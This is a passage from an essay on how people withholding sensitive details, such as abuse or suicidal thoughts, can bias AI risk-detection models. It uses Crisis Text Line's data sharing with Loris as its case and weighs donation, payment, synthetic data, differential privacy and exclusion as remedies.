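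The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, defended some of the charity's uses of data but regretted this one. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), she writes that the board had refused offers to buy the data outright, and that some members hoped Loris would bring in money. She voted for the plan because she thought teaching more people to handle crises might reduce the need for a crisis line. The terms of service allowed the sharing, but boyd writes that she knew people in crisis would not read them.

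Crisis Text Line ended its data-sharing arrangement with Loris within days of Politico reporting it on 28 January 2022. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity said it had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. EPIC (2022) argued that using messages from people in crisis for commercial research was wrong, no matter how carefully the charity had removed identifying details. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* asked whether people would keep texting if a message told them their conversation would help build a customer-support tool.

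There is no visible sign that people stopped texting Crisis Text Line. *United In Empathy* reports about 1.3 million conversations in 2021, Crisis Text Line (2023) reports more than 1.3 million in 2022, and a later edition of *United in Empathy* analysed 1.3 million from 2023. Because these totals are rounded, the number could have fallen by as much as 7% between 2021 and 2023. Growing demand could also have hidden a loss of worried texters, and many people in crisis had probably never heard of Loris. We can't tell from these totals whether those who did text left more out.

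### Models that look for abuse or suicide risk

Crisis Text Line also used texters' messages to improve the software that orders its queue. When there are too few counsellors, the software analyses texters' first messages and moves the people who seem most at risk to the front. boyd thought the charity had a duty to keep improving this software with texters' data, even without their direct consent, because a faster reply could save a life. She acknowledged that the signals the software relies on "can be biased".

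Withholding could make such bias worse. If people who hide suicidal thoughts are missing from the data, or are recorded as not having them, a model may learn to recognise only people who state such thoughts openly. It might then give low priority to someone who writes that they can't sleep and are tired of everything.

The usual tests could miss this failure because they often compare a model's predictions with the same incomplete records. Suppose that 100 of a clinic's patients are living with abuse and 50 have told their doctor. A model that reads the notes flags 45 of those 50, and 15 of the 50 who kept quiet. It finds 60% of the cases, but a test based on the records would show 90% and count the 15 correct warnings about silent patients as false alarms. If ten more patients then keep quiet because of a recording, and the model does as well as before with each group, the test would still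 show 90%, while the share of cases it finds would fall to 54%. Scribes that omit symptoms patients did mention would add further errors.

In *When AI Colludes*, Tahseen (2026) argues from psychiatry that people with severe depression often withdraw, so they probably write less of the public text that language models learn from. A patient who fears detention in hospital may play down psychotic symptoms, while one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Tahseen says these effects on training text are hypotheses that nobody has quantified in any particular dataset.

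The risk is probably greater for a narrow model trained only on patients' notes or crisis messages than for a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot also learns about abuse and suicide from textbooks and research papers, which don't depend on how much its users disclose.

### Remedies for biased training data

Unlike training on everything by default, asking people to donate past conversations can't change what they typed in them. Zhang and colleagues' participants, for example, had already had the conversations they donated. This advantage disappears if the company also trains on ordinary chats, because users who object to training may already have held back or opted out. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a 2026 blog post, advises readers to opt out by default unless they benefit directly.

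Payment might bring some of these people back. Peukert and colleagues propose paying contributors, which makes sense for photographers who fear losing income. But $20 is little compensation for the risk of losing custody of a child, and it may mainly attract people who need the money or have little to fear. Conversations also involve people who never agreed to donate anything. Reierson, a former Crisis Text Line volunteer, objects that the charity shared volunteers' words as well as texters'.

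Synthetic data are conversations that a model invents. A developer can generate as many about abuse as it likes, which corrects the topic's share of the training data without using more private chats. But the model can't be relied on to invent realistic versions of cases it has never encountered, so synthetic data have much the same weakness as reweighting. A generator trained on real disclosures might also reproduce parts of them.

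Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of training. The probability of any result with that person's data is at most *e*^ε times the probability without it, and the reverse also holds. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so including someone's conversations could raise the chance of a result from 1% to at most 1.11%. Developers usually enforce the limit by capping each contribution's influence and adding random noise.

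Differential privacy protects people from a model that might repeat their words, but it makes rare situations harder to learn. If only three people describe a particular kind of abuse, the model can't learn much about it unless each of them noticeably influences the model. Differential privacy also doesn't stop staff from reading the original chats or a court from demanding them, and the British users worried more about both of these than about training. It will therefore do little to make users more candid unless they understand it and training was their main concern.

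The simplest remedy is not to train on sensitive conversations. In the formula, this reduces *k*₁ and the topic's share of the data to zero. In practice, software would have to find these conversations, and it would catch "he hit me again" more easily than "things are tense at home". It would tend to remove the frank conversations, which a model for detecting abuse needs, and leave the guarded ones.

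A reasonable compromise would be to exclude sensitive chats from ordinary training as far as possible, and to build models for detecting abuse or suicide risk from conversations people chose to donate. Developers would still need examples from people who kept quiet. They could ask survivors who once hid abuse how they answered their doctor's questions at the time, and test whether the model detects abuse from those answers.
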